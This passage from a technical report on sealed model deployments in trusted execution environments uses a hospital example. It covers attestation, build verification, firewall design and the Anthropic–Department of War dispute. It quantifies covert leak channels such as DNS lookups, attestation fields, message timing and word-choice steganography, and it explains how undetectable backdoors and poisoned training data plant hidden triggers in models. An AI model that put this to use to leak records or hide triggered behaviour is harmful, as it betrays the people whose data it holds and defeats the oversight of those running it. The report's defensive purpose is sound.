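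The developer would also need proof of where the server is. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a TDX report from a server at the hosting company OVH looks the same as one from a server in an attacker's garage. One answer is Proof of Cloud, a registry in which people physically verify that a provider controls particular hardware, but it is at an early stage, and checking every CPU by hand does not scale to large fleets. A custodian also does not protect against its own government. In 2023 the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which are demands for records that usually come with a gag order. Such a letter might not compel a hardware attack, but a developer worried about governments should ask which country's laws apply to the custodian.

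Site inspections are more compatible with keeping the server in the hospital. An inspector can compare serial numbers, examine the memory slots and look for equipment that should not be there. This catches a device that is still in place, but it doesn't reveal that someone extracted a key last month with a device since removed. Measuring the memory's speed no longer helps against something like DDRop. Unannounced visits are more useful than scheduled ones. They mainly make an attack riskier for the individual who attempts it, so the contract should give the developer the right to cut off the model if the recipient refuses entry.

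Only new processors can correct the underlying weakness in memory encryption. Current server TEEs produce the same encrypted result whenever they write the same data to the same place under the same key, so an observer can recognise patterns. They also lack freshness, the guarantee that memory holds the latest version of the data. Intel's older SGX for personal computers had stronger protection but supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory. Intel gave up that protection to support 1 TB. A model that fills the hospital's 95 GiB GPUs would not have fit within the older limit.

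Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers a microcode repair impossible, and Sakurai judges it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for robust hardware fixes. AMD added a startup check against one earlier memory attack, but the Battering RAM attack bypassed it. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will concentrate on TDX and add protected device connections and quantum-resistant cryptography. Neither addition detects old data in memory, so a developer evaluating a future server should ask whether its memory encryption does. Servers already in use would remain exposed for as long as they run, even if future ones had this protection.

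The remaining option, which requires no confidence in the hardware, is to send only models whose loss the developer can tolerate. Before shipping, the developer assumes that the recipient will eventually read the weights and works out the consequences. A smaller model trained to summarise records would meet the hospital's needs. A model that could help its holder carry out serious cyberattacks should stay in a building the developer controls, even if the hospital's server passes every check.

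## How the recipient can check what the sealed software does with its data

The memory encryption that keeps the hospital's administrators from reading the weights also keeps them from watching the program that reads patient records. They can see the guest image's hash in the attestation report, but a hash only identifies a program and doesn't show what it does. Sadeghi and Stüble made this point in 2004, and Imamura (2026) applies it to secret software in *Attestable Audit*. If the recipient can neither read nor rebuild the program, a matching hash confirms only that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE".

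*Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on AI safety audits in which both sides have secrets, warns that untrusted code in a trusted execution environment (TEE) might copy all of a user's data and send it out. NVIDIA's *Scope* aims for the developer to get no customer data, outputs or telemetry unless the data owner allows it, but attestation cannot enforce this.

### From a promise to a public log

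The hospital can ask the developer for better evidence. The table starts with the weakest kind.

| Check | What it catches | Cost to the developer | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's promise | Nothing directly, but it supports a legal claim | Liability | Only if a leak comes to light some other way |
| Signed image | Changes that someone else made after signing | Very little | The signature check fails; a leak built in by the developer stays hidden |
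| Component list | Outside software with known flaws | Reveals which products it uses | A listed version appears in a vulnerability database; an omitted component stays hidden |
| Third-party audit | Leaks and flaws that the auditor finds in one version | Fees, and one outsider sees the code | The auditor reports a problem; a missed one stays hidden |
| Source review under confidentiality | The same, with a reviewer the recipient chooses | A customer's reviewer sees trade secrets | The reviewer finds a problem, unless the image came from different source code |
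| Reproducible build | An image that does not match the reviewed source | Engineering work on the build process | The rebuilt image has a different hash |
| Public log of every image | A special image made for one customer | Outsiders can see and question every release | The running image's hash is missing from the log, or an entry has no explanation |

The later checks depend on the earlier ones. Rebuilding an image is of little use if nobody has read the source, and outsiders can learn little from a log of hashes unless they can also examine the images.

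A signature proves that the image came from the developer, but the hospital is trying to check the developer. The signature is mainly useful after a leak, because the developer can't deny having released the image.

An audit or source review covers one version, so the report should state the hash of the image the reviewer examined. The hospital can then compare it with the hash its own server reports. The reviewer should also check less obvious places where a prompt can end up, such as error messages, crash dumps and temporary files.

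Developers will resist showing their source code, but the hospital can cite NVIDIA's own architecture when it asks for a review. NVIDIA suggests a source review for high-assurance deployments, particularly those where code handles customers' data. It also lists third-party audits, component lists and evidence of reproducible builds as possible additions. In the container version, NVIDIA refers to regulated data instead of customers' data, and patient records fit both descriptions. Several hospitals with the same image could share one reviewer.

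### Rebuilding the image from its source

A source review is evidence about the running image only if someone can show that the image was built from that source. A reproducible build makes this possible, because anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools and settings gets an identical file, and therefore the same hash.

Few developers offer this. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 applications that run in Intel's or AMD's TEEs, most from a public list of SGX projects and the rest from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces. It classed 91% as not reproducible. Testing an application required its source code and either a reference measurement or a released program to compare against, and the developers of 88 applications did not provide both. The researchers compiled 25 of the remaining 27 and reproduced the measurements of ten,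 three of them only with unpublished information from the developers.

Many of the technical problems that make a build hard to reproduce have known solutions. These problems include build tools that insert the current time into the file or process files in whatever order the disk returns them. Some projects also put secret material inside the protected program, so no outsider can reproduce the program. The larger obstacle was a lack of interest. Only one of the 12 SGX developers whom Wilde and colleagues interviewed said reproducibility was a priority. The hospital should have its reviewer rebuild the image before it signs a contract, since the rebuild may fail if the developer has never tried one.

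A matching rebuild can still mislead if the build tools are compromised. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) describes malicious code hidden in strip, a standard utility that removes unneeded information from finished programs. Strip runs after the compiler, so the source code stays clean. Anyone who rebuilds the software with the same copy of strip reproduces the malicious code exactly, so the hashes match. The hospital's reviewer should obtain build tools independently of the developer and, where possible, choose tools with a different version history from the developer's.

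### Checking code that the developer will not show

A developer may refuse to let anyone read its code. Imamura proposes two programs that would process the code inside TEEs. One builds the image and certifies that source code with a certain hash produced an image with a certain measurement. The other runs automated checks on the source and certifies the results. The hospital confirms that both certificates refer to the same source and build settings, and that the measurement matches its own server's. It then knows, without seeing the code, that the running image was built from source that received those results. Both programs must be open to inspection, or the hospital would have to trust whoever wrote them.

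*Kettle* (2026) compares such attested builds with reproducible ones. An attested build saves the recipient the work of rebuilding, but the recipient has to trust the TEE hardware that signed the certificate. A developer with physical access to that hardware could use an attack like TEE.fail to forge a certificate. Imamura therefore recommends that a neutral third party host both programs.

The method is at an early stage. Imamura's prototype checked the syntax of a Python script and ran Bandit, a tool that scans for security flaws, which is much simpler than auditing an inference server. A developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so the recipient should specify in advance which checks it requires. But a dishonest developer who knows the checks can adjust a hidden leak until the scanner misses it, so certified scans are better at catching carelessness than deliberate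 spying.

### A small outer layer around secret weights

The developer can make inspection easier by publishing the software around the weights, since sealing only has to hide the weights themselves. The published software would start the virtual machine, receive prompts, run the model and write the logs, and it would load the encrypted weights as a separate file. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* allows this, since the weights can come from encrypted storage or a download after startup instead of being part of the image.

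Weights are numbers, so they can't open a network connection or write a file on their own. Everything the model produces passes through the outer layer, so a reviewer who understands that layer can work out where the hospital's data may go. Some common file formats for weights can contain code that runs when a program loads the file, so the outer layer should accept only formats that hold nothing but data. Reviewing the outer layer does not remove the separate risk posed by what the model has learned to write in its answers.

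In a version Imamura describes, an open-source server hashes the secret weights and includes the hash in the attestation evidence. The recipient can then tell when the weights have changed without being able to read them.

Some developers will want to hide their inference code too, perhaps because it runs faster than their competitors'. The outer layer then has to confine code that the recipient has never seen. Hunt, Zhu and colleagues (2016) built such a system, *Ryoan*. Its trusted part is a sandbox, a program that restricts what another program can do. The sandbox runs in an SGX TEE and loads the service provider's secret module, and the user checks the sandbox's attestation.

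Before the module receives any user data, it may read files and use the network to prepare itself. Once it receives a request, it loses all access to the operating system and can create temporary files only in protected memory. The sandbox pads or cuts the module's output to a length set by the input's size, so the module cannot use the length to signal what it has read. After each request, the sandbox deletes the module or resets it to its state before the data arrived, so nothing carries over to the next request.

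In Hunt and colleagues' system, a module could still leak data through its running time. If it can finish after any of eight set intervals, its choice reveals three bits per request. They also did not address leaks through hardware, such as the processor's cache. The four test applications, which included spam filtering and health analysis, ran 27% to 419% slower than on ordinary Linux. Those figures come from a laptop and partly from simulated hardware, so they are weak evidence of the slowdown on a modern GPU server.

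Ryoan tries to prevent a module from secretly signaling to the operator of the machine. The hospital operates its own machine, so such a signal would reach only the hospital unless the developer had a way to collect it. The reset rule matters more to the hospital, because without it an image could store records for months and send them all out the next time someone opened a connection. A full reset is awkward on inference servers because they process several users' requests together and keep parts of earlier conversations in memory for speed. The outer layer could instead erase each conversation when it ends and restart the inference code every night.

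Another approach is to check the secret code before it runs. In *Confidential Attestation* (2020), a small program that both sides can inspect receives the provider's code and tests it against agreed security rules. Each side uses attestation to verify this program, the provider before handing over its code and the data owner before sending data. The same arrangement would suit a sealed deployment, where the developer needs assurance that the program will not reveal the weights and the hospital needs the same assurance about its records.

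### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a very large AI service, handles requests too demanding for a user's own device. It started in 2024 on servers with Apple's own chips. Before a device sends data, it checks the server's measurements against a public log, as Converge Digest explains. Apple also publishes the service's software, which outside researchers can study.

In June 2026 Apple announced that it was extending the service to Google's data centres (MacRumors, *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers*, 8 June 2026). The new servers combine Intel processors with TDX, Google's Titan security chip and NVIDIA GPUs, which NVIDIA identifies as protected Blackwell models. This hardware is therefore more like that of a sealed deployment than Apple's own servers were.

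In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all the compiled programs (binaries), along with research tools and access to live servers in a research mode. Researchers can analyse a compiled program, although this takes longer than reading its source. Apple also applies the same rules to the host's software as to the software inside the TEE, so a flaw in the TEE alone should not expose users. It keeps a permanent ledger of the hardware, and components that could leak user data must satisfy roots of trust from at least two independent vendors. Each copy of the inference software that users share runs only briefly before a fresh one replaces it, which limits what a compromised copy could collect.

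Not all of these measures were in place when Apple announced the Google version. Apple said this version would gradually reach its full protections during a summer preview, and that an updated security guide would follow later in the year. Anyone who wants to copy the design should rely on the published software and the guide rather than the announcement.

A smaller developer could publish its images in the same way, but it would attract far fewer researchers and might have to pay someone to inspect them. The hospital does have an advantage over Apple's users because it can negotiate a right to refuse a version, whereas Apple alone approves the software that its devices trust.

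### What Cohere tells its customers

Cohere's *Supported Models* confirms that its encrypted Model Vault is a hosted service. It is still a useful example because Cohere writes the software that reads the customer's prompts and has to persuade the customer that Cohere itself cannot see them.

Cohere's *Security Model* lists Cohere itself among the parties that the customer does not have to trust. This depends on the software inside the TEE, because, as Cohere's *Remote Attestation* acknowledges, "whatever runs inside the TEE can see your plaintext". Cohere says that its code is open source and reproducibly built. Kerner had reported that Cohere planned to publish the full serving software. A customer that relies on Cohere's claim should have someone rebuild the image, because Wilde and colleagues' attempts at rebuilding often failed.

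The Cohere OHTTP proxy runs on the customer's side and checks the service before each session. It compares the service's measurements with policies that Cohere publishes as signed releases, which it records in Rekor, a public log. The proxy then encrypts the prompt with a key whose private half exists only inside the attested environment. On AMD machines the proxy examines the CPU's evidence itself, while on Intel machines it relies on a token from Intel Trust Authority.

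The customer should also inspect and rebuild the proxy, since it handles every prompt before encryption. The green shield in Cohere's web application does not replace these checks. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* calls the shield informational, because nothing ties it to the customer's actual connection.

Cohere also lists the remaining risks, including side channels, attacks that need deep physical access, and what an observer can learn from the timing and size of messages. Some firmware from the hardware vendor and the cloud platform is closed source, so attestation can show its version but customers cannot examine the code. A recipient could ask the developer of a sealed model for a list that is at least as frank.

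### Logs and the limits of NVIDIA's tests

NVIDIA's virtual-machine architecture disables logins and keeps the guest image small. The image should contain the inference server, the attestation client, startup logic, GPU libraries, certificate setup and health checks, and "nothing else". A reviewer can compare the actual image with this list and ask about anything extra.

In NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, the developer decides which events the software reports, and the platform operator decides whether to collect them. Logging of prompts and answers "should be off by default". That default is a weak safeguard if someone can later change it through a setting the measurement does not cover. The hospital should ask the developer to remove the option from the image, or at least include the setting in the measurement, so that turning logging on changes the hash and blocks release of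 the model key.

The nine tests in NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* cover attestation, key release, updates and attempts by administrators to get in, but none checks what the image does with a prompt.

The hospital can also run a simple test of its own by inventing a patient with a name that appears nowhere else, sending the record to the model, and then searching every log, performance report and readable disk for the name. It should repeat this with malformed and oversized records and with requests it interrupts halfway, because programs often write more to their logs when something goes wrong. This would catch careless logging but not a developer that encrypts the name before storing it, so the hospital still needs the source review.

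### Proof of which model answered

Even if the outer layer has been reviewed, it could load different weights from those the developer promised. Property attestation can address this by certifying a fact about a computation, such as which model produced an answer. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a property attestation system for large language models, built on a server with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100.

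For each request, software in the confidential virtual machine separately hashes the query, the model, the answer and the tokenizer, which converts text into the units that the model processes. The software combines these hashes and the GPU's attestation into evidence, which the Intel hardware signs. For a longer conversation, the evidence also includes a hash of the history. The hospital already has the query and the answer, so it can calculate their hashes itself. It compares the model's hash with the one in its contract.

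The system can certify test results in the same way. Suppose the developer shows that a model with a particular hash got a certain score on an agreed set of medical summaries. If the hospital's evidence contains the same hash, the hospital knows that the tested model wrote its summaries, even though it has never seen the weights.

Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of less than 11% for common operations, compared with the same protected machine without the added measurements. Their inference tests used models with roughly 4 billion to 8 billion parameters. The overhead was much higher for some work on large datasets. One statistical analysis took 577 minutes instead of 332 when the software read and hashed the data from disk piece by piece. A hospital that only queries a model would not need this.

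The evidence covers only the inputs and outputs that the software measures. If the image also saved a copy of the query, all the hashes would still match. The hospital can therefore use the proof to confirm which model it is using, but it needs the image review to establish where the records go.

### Updates

An update can undo any of this assurance. Suppose the hospital's reviewer has approved release 12 of the image and the developer sends release 13. A new kernel, driver or inference server changes the measurement, and under NVIDIA's rules the key service withholds the production key until someone approves the new value. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires new measurements and a policy change for each new image. At this point the hospital needs a contractual right to approve new reference values.

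The weights may change without changing the image's hash, particularly if the image downloads them after startup. The hospital should require the weights' hash in the attestation evidence and approve changes to it separately. Imamura notes a similar gap for software libraries that a program loads from outside the audited package.

NVIDIA also tells operators to keep the old reference values so they can return to the previous image if an update fails. This is sensible for reliability, but it means the key service will still accept an older image after someone has found a leak in it. The contract should require the key service to remove the values of any image with a known leak.

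A full review of every release would be slow and expensive. A reviewer who has the source code of releases 12 and 13 can read only the changes, then rebuild release 13 to confirm that the image contains nothing else. The developer could supply routine updates for review a month in advance, while release 12 keeps running. An urgent security fix may have to be installed after a review of a day or two, with a fuller review afterwards.

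The hospital also has to make sure that its own tools do not approve updates automatically. Cohere says its proxy for AMD machines downloads new policies and installs them after verifying their signatures. This keeps a hosted service running smoothly, but the customer may start sending data to new software before anyone on its side has read it. For a sealed model, the hospital should insist on a setting that accepts only the hashes its reviewer has approved.

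## How the recipient can stop contact with the developer

The hospital cannot see what the sealed software is doing, but it owns the cable, the switch and the firewall between the server and the outside world. It can therefore block a leak without knowing whether the software would cause one, and the block works even if the reviewer missed something or a vendor signed a false report. NVIDIA leaves network security outside the protected environment to the recipient, since its confidential containers do not cover it. NVIDIA also gives the data owner control over telemetry, the automatic reports on how software is running, but the hospital has this control only as far as its firewall enforces it.

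### Closing every connection and reopening a few

The hospital should first block all traffic out of the server. The block has to cover services that administrators often leave open, such as clock synchronisation, the server's separate management port, and DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. DNS can leak data even when the firewall stops every other connection. The image can put data in a made-up name under a domain the developer owns and then look up that name. The hospital's own DNS server passes the request along until it reaches the developer, and a name can be up to 253 characters long. Storing a fixed list of addresses on the server removes the need for lookups.

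The hospital needs to be just as strict inside its own network, because a program that cannot reach the internet directly might reach an office computer that can. The server should accept requests only from the approved gateway and send answers only to it. VMware, a maker of virtualisation software, demonstrated this separation on an AI system with eight H100 GPUs. It put firewall rules between all the components, then traced individual packets to confirm that the rules stopped unauthorised traffic, including traffic to an outside database. VMware wrote the rules as code, so a reviewer can more easily compare versions and spot a new exception.

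The hospital blocks all outgoing connections from the server, runs the model on invented records for several weeks, and logs each connection the server attempts. The trial should include a restart, an update, a deliberate crash and the end of a month, because some connections occur only then. The hospital also asks the developer for a written list of connections and compares it with the log. Any attempt missing from the list needs an explanation before the hospital uses real records.

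NVIDIA's deployment checklist calls for a similar record of allowed destinations, DNS settings, certificates and service identities. It makes the software provider and the key-release authority responsible for running the local copy of attestation data, so a hospital that wants to do this itself has to arrange it separately.

The hospital then decides whether to keep each connection, remove it or route it through a proxy, an intermediary that inspects and forwards messages.

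| Connection | Legitimate content | What could hide in it | What the hospital can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key request | Attestation report and a public key | Data in the fields that the guest fills in | Pass it through a proxy in readable form |
| Revocation check | Certificate numbers out, status back | Data disguised as certificate numbers or nonces | Remove it and answer from a local copy |
| Reference values | Firmware versions out, hashes back | Data disguised as version names | Remove it and answer from a local copy |
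| Updates | File names out, files back | Data in the file names or the order of requests | Remove it; staff download the files on another machine |
| Usage counts | One number a month | Data in the last digits or in extra fields | Remove it and count requests at the gateway |
| Telemetry and error reports | Speed, memory use, crash details | Prompts in a crash report, or anything at all if the report is encrypted | Remove it; staff send selected reports by hand |

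In NVIDIA's container design, the guest itself requests updates and, according to NVIDIA, pulls encrypted images and models directly into protected memory. The hospital can keep these requests on its own machines by hosting the registry and keeping local copies of the attestation data, provided the copies refresh everything on a fixed schedule. A copy that fetched items only when the image requested them would pass on any information the image had encoded in its requests.

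The developer and the hospital need to negotiate how usage is reported. The developer has to bill the hospital and keep records that NVIDIA can audit, and it may not want to rely on the hospital's own figures. The image could sign its count to prevent under-reporting, but a typical signature adds 64 bytes that the hospital cannot interpret, or 768 bytes a year with monthly bills. Either a fixed annual fee or a right to audit the gateway's records avoids the issue.

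### How much a permitted connection could carry

The guest would normally encrypt its connection to the key service, but the hospital can require it to send its request unencrypted. The hospital's proxy then checks the format, forwards the request and returns the reply. This doesn't make the weights less safe, because an attestation report contains nothing that the developer needs to hide from the hospital, and the key service already encrypts the model key so that only the guest can read it.

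Data could still leak through the parts of the report that the guest fills in. AMD's and Intel's reports each have a 64-byte field for guest data, which normally holds a hash of the guest's public key. If the proxy allows one report a day and fixes or checks everything else in the message, the field can carry at most 64 × 365 = 23,360 bytes a year. One megabyte of encrypted telemetry a day adds up to 365 megabytes a year, which is 15,625 times as much.

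The following table translates both amounts into patient records, at one byte per character and without compression.

| | 64-byte field, one report a day | Encrypted telemetry, 1 MB a day |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes a year | 23,360 | 365,000,000 |
| Full summaries of 2,000 characters | 11 | 182,500 |
| Entries with a name, date of birth and diagnosis code (64 bytes) | 365 | 5.7 million |
| Entries with only a patient number and diagnosis code (6 bytes) | 3,893 | 60.8 million |

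The telemetry could carry full summaries of more patients than most hospitals admit in a year. The attestation field could not carry the hospital's whole database, but it could reveal another patient's diagnosis every day. One leaked diagnosis could seriously harm a hospital that treats politicians or celebrities.

A small channel is also more dangerous when someone can combine it with a large one. The image could encrypt thousands of records, store them on the server's disk and send only the 32-byte key through the small channel. The encrypted records would leave when a technician returned a failed disk under warranty, so the hospital should destroy old disks on site.

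The yearly limit of 23,360 bytes per virtual machine also depends on how often reports leave. If the proxy let one machine send a report every minute, that machine could send 33.6 megabytes a year. Under the original limit, the hospital's eight machines could together send 186,880 bytes a year. A malicious image might be designed to crash so that it creates extra key requests, so the proxy should hold back any requests beyond an agreed number until staff have investigated the cause.

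The proxy can also check that the 64-byte field is the hash of the public key in the same request. A dishonest image could still put hidden data in place of a real public key, which is 32 bytes long in one common scheme, so the check can halve the amount of data leaked this way but can't prevent the leak. The GPU's report also contains a nonce. If the guest chooses that nonce, it can hide data there as well, so the verifier should supply it instead.

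### Leaks that a firewall does not stop

Some of the model's answers leave the hospital for legitimate reasons, in letters to patients, insurers and other clinics. An image designed to leak data could hide one patient's data in another patient's letter. Each choice between two equivalent words can carry one bit, so 48 such choices are enough for a patient number and a diagnosis code. Invisible characters can carry far more, so a normal-looking letter could contain a complete record. Software at the gateway can remove these characters, and a doctor who rewrites parts of the letter will disturb a code based on word choice. The developer would still have to obtain the letter, so this is an unlikely way to collect data in bulk.

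A public chatbot would make it much easier for the developer to reach the image, because the developer's staff could pose as patients and ask a question that makes the image release stored data. If the hospital wants a chatbot, it should run the chatbot in a separate virtual machine that never receives patient records.

The timing of a message can carry data even when the hospital checks every byte. If the image can send its daily report at any second of the day, the 86,400 possible times can encode about 16 bits a day, or roughly 750 bytes a year. The proxy can prevent this by holding each report until a fixed time, such as 3 a.m. Key requests after an unplanned restart cannot wait that long, but they should be rare.

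Tools that let a model act as an agent, for example by searching the web, sending email or booking appointments, create a larger opening. These tools often run on other hospital computers, so their traffic doesn't pass through the sealed server's firewall. A web address can easily hold 2,000 characters, enough for a full summary, so an agent that can open any address can send that summary to whoever runs the site.

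The hospital should therefore treat each tool as an exception to its firewall and limit what the model can send through the tool. Instead of typing free text into a search engine, an agent that checks drug interactions could choose from a list of 20,000 drugs, which limits it to about 14 bits per lookup. If the hospital keeps the drug database on its own premises, the lookup reveals nothing to outsiders. A member of staff should approve the text and address of each email, but is unlikely to notice a well-hidden code.

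### What the developer loses under each arrangement

The hospital has four main ways to restrict contact, and the stricter ones disadvantage the developer more. A proxy forwards only a few messages, which it checks first. A key service on the hospital's premises means the server doesn't have to request keys from outside. A one-way link, or data diode, is hardware that can transmit in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. An air gap means that no network connects the server's site to the outside.

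| Arrangement | Updates | Billing | Withdrawal of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | The hospital fetches them and chooses when to install them | Monthly count | The developer refuses the next key request |
| Local key service | The same | Monthly count or fixed fee | Only through an expiry date or renewal rule set in advance |
| Inward one-way link | The developer can send them at any time | Fixed fee, or a count that staff report separately | The developer stops sending renewals |
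| Air gap | Staff carry them in on disks | Fixed fee, or a count that staff report separately | The developer stops supplying renewals on disk |

The one-way link and the air gap both require a local key service, because neither can carry both a key request and its answer. Under either arrangement, the developer can keep some power to withdraw access by requiring renewals. For example, it could supply a signed file every month that allows the key service to operate for another 30 days. This works only if the hospital cannot turn back the service's clock.

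Industrial sites often use a one-way link to send monitoring data out while keeping attackers from sending commands in. The hospital needs a link in the opposite direction, so that it can receive updates and revocation data without letting patient records out. An inward link suits a recipient that needs current security data but cannot permit outgoing traffic.

Staff can undo an air gap with a single disk. If a technician carries usage logs out each month on a one-terabyte drive, that drive can hold about 43 million times as much as the attestation field carries in a year. Disks that enter the site should stay there, and staff can copy a usage count onto paper instead. An air gap also delays urgent firmware fixes, which endangers the developer's weights as well as the hospital's data.

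A proxy is the best choice for the hospital. It reduces the outgoing traffic to a small amount that the hospital can inspect, and the developer can still bill for usage and withdraw the model. A defence ministry might reasonably insist on an air gap and pay a fixed fee. The developer would then learn almost nothing about how the ministry uses the model, and cutting off access could take weeks.

### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

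In 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, went to court partly over whether a developer could interfere with a model the military was already running. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute in detail. The Department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. After Anthropic refused to drop these limits, the Department designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026.

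In a memo giving the Department's reasons, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation, and described Claude as "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Anthropic denied this. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) quotes Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, as telling the court that the company "does not have the access required to disable the technology". In April, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it also had no visibility into its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

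Anthropic's technical evidence, which the California court found undisputed, was that after supplying the model it could not access, alter or shut it down, or see the Department's prompts. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave prompts risk scores, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not affect the model. This left Anthropic able to enforce its two limits only through the contract, because it had no direct way to see whether the Department was keeping to them.

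The government then changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. In later filings, the government said that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern" and warned instead of a "poisoned" new version. On 27 August the court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The court noted that the Department tests each new model and decides when to deploy it.

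On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a broader law. The majority said that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic had said it had no kill switch, but the majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The dissenting judge thought the law covered only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, which would exclude a company that openly enforces its terms.

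The ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request.

The California court's description of the Department's system mentions no TEE, attestation or encrypted weights, so as far as that description shows, the system was not a sealed deployment in the sense used here. Anthropic lacked access because other organisations ran the machines and the network. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic had deployed its models on the government's classified networks.

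Sealing can give a developer the power that Anthropic said it lacked, so a similar assurance about a sealed model may not hold. A developer that runs the key service can stop the model at its next restart by refusing the model key. The hospital should ask who can refuse the key, whether the key expires and whether the model needs renewals to keep running. To be as independent as the Department was, a recipient would need a local key service with a key that never expires, which few developers are likely to accept.

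The appeals court's point about updates applies to both sealed and unsealed models. The hospital can cut the connection to keep the developer from changing release 12, but it will eventually need the security fixes in release 13, which the developer will also have built.

A hospital negotiating a contract can also learn from how the two sides planned to end their relationship. The Department gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models and engineering support for as long as the transition required and the government allowed. In a sealed deployment, the recipient can keep using the model during such a period only if the key service keeps releasing the model key, so the hospital's contract should require this for six months after either side gives notice.

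## Hidden behaviour in weights the recipient cannot read

The US government's fear that a new version of Claude might arrive poisoned applies to any sealed model. Even if the hospital's reviewer has read every line of the guest image and found nothing wrong, the weights are billions of numbers that nobody at the hospital can examine. Attestation shows which weights the server has loaded, and property attestation can show that an answer came from them, but neither shows how the model will behave in future.

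Someone could have trained the model to behave well until it meets a trigger, such as a phrase or a date, and then to act against the recipient. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares such a backdoor to a learned conditional instruction. Malware scanners look for harmful code, so they do not find the backdoor. The hospital's network is closed off, so it has less reason to fear theft than a bad summary, such as one that omits a drug allergy whenever a record contains a certain name. A model that controls tools could do more damage.

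An honest developer that trains on text from the internet could ship a backdoor without knowing it. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents in the training data planted a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. A model can do harm even without a backdoor. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) points out that a model inside a TEE can still reveal sensitive inputs through its answers.

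### The 2022 proof that some backdoors escape every test

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret backdoor key. With the key, the company can change a few digits in any application so that the model approves it.

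They proved two results, one for an inspector who can only query the model and one for an inspector who can see everything inside it.

| | Inspector can only query | Inspector sees weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two types of network with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights |
| How the attacker plants the backdoor | Adds a digital-signature check | Tampers with the random numbers used in training |
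| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems, or a statistical problem called sparse PCA, are hard |
| What the inspector cannot feasibly do | Find one input on which the model differs from a clean one | Distinguish the model from a clean one |
| What an observer learns from a triggered input | Nothing that helps to make another | How to trigger the backdoor on any input |

The first construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The backdoored classifier treats part of each input as a message *m* and the rest as a possible signature *s*. It gives the attacker's chosen answer when *s* is a valid signature of *m*, and otherwise gives the original classifier's answer, *h*(*m*, *s*).

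Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the model passes any accuracy test. A tester would have to forge a signature to expose the hidden behaviour. At a common security level, guessing one takes about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, or about 10<sup>22</sup> years at a billion attempts per second. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist. Most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption.

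An inspector who saw the weights might notice the signature check, although they still could not trigger the backdoor. The second construction has no such check to notice. It uses networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never adjusts. The attacker draws these numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern, and a small change to the input that matches the pattern reverses the classifier's answer. Because the backdoor is in the random numbers, the attacker can plant it while following the prescribed training method on the prescribed data. For one of the two network types, telling the patterned numbers from truly random ones is as hard as the lattice problems behind post-quantum cryptography.

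Goldwasser and colleagues call the second result a proof of concept, and it does not cover large language models, whose developers adjust every layer. The first result matters more to the hospital because the hospital can only query its model. That result is a theorem about classifiers, but in 2024 Draguns and colleagues carried the idea over to transformers, the type of network behind language models, by building cryptographic functions directly into the weights (cited in Kaneko 2026, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*).

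Kaneko also proved that an outsider who only poisons training data has less power than the developer. If the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, the training process has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can learn it too. In an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, attacker and defender both reached 91% accuracy on a simple secret rule, and neither did better than chance on a cryptographically hard one. The result helps an honest developer investigating poisoned data, but it gives the hospital no protection against the developer, which can write to the weights directly.

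### Sleeper Agents and the search for detectors

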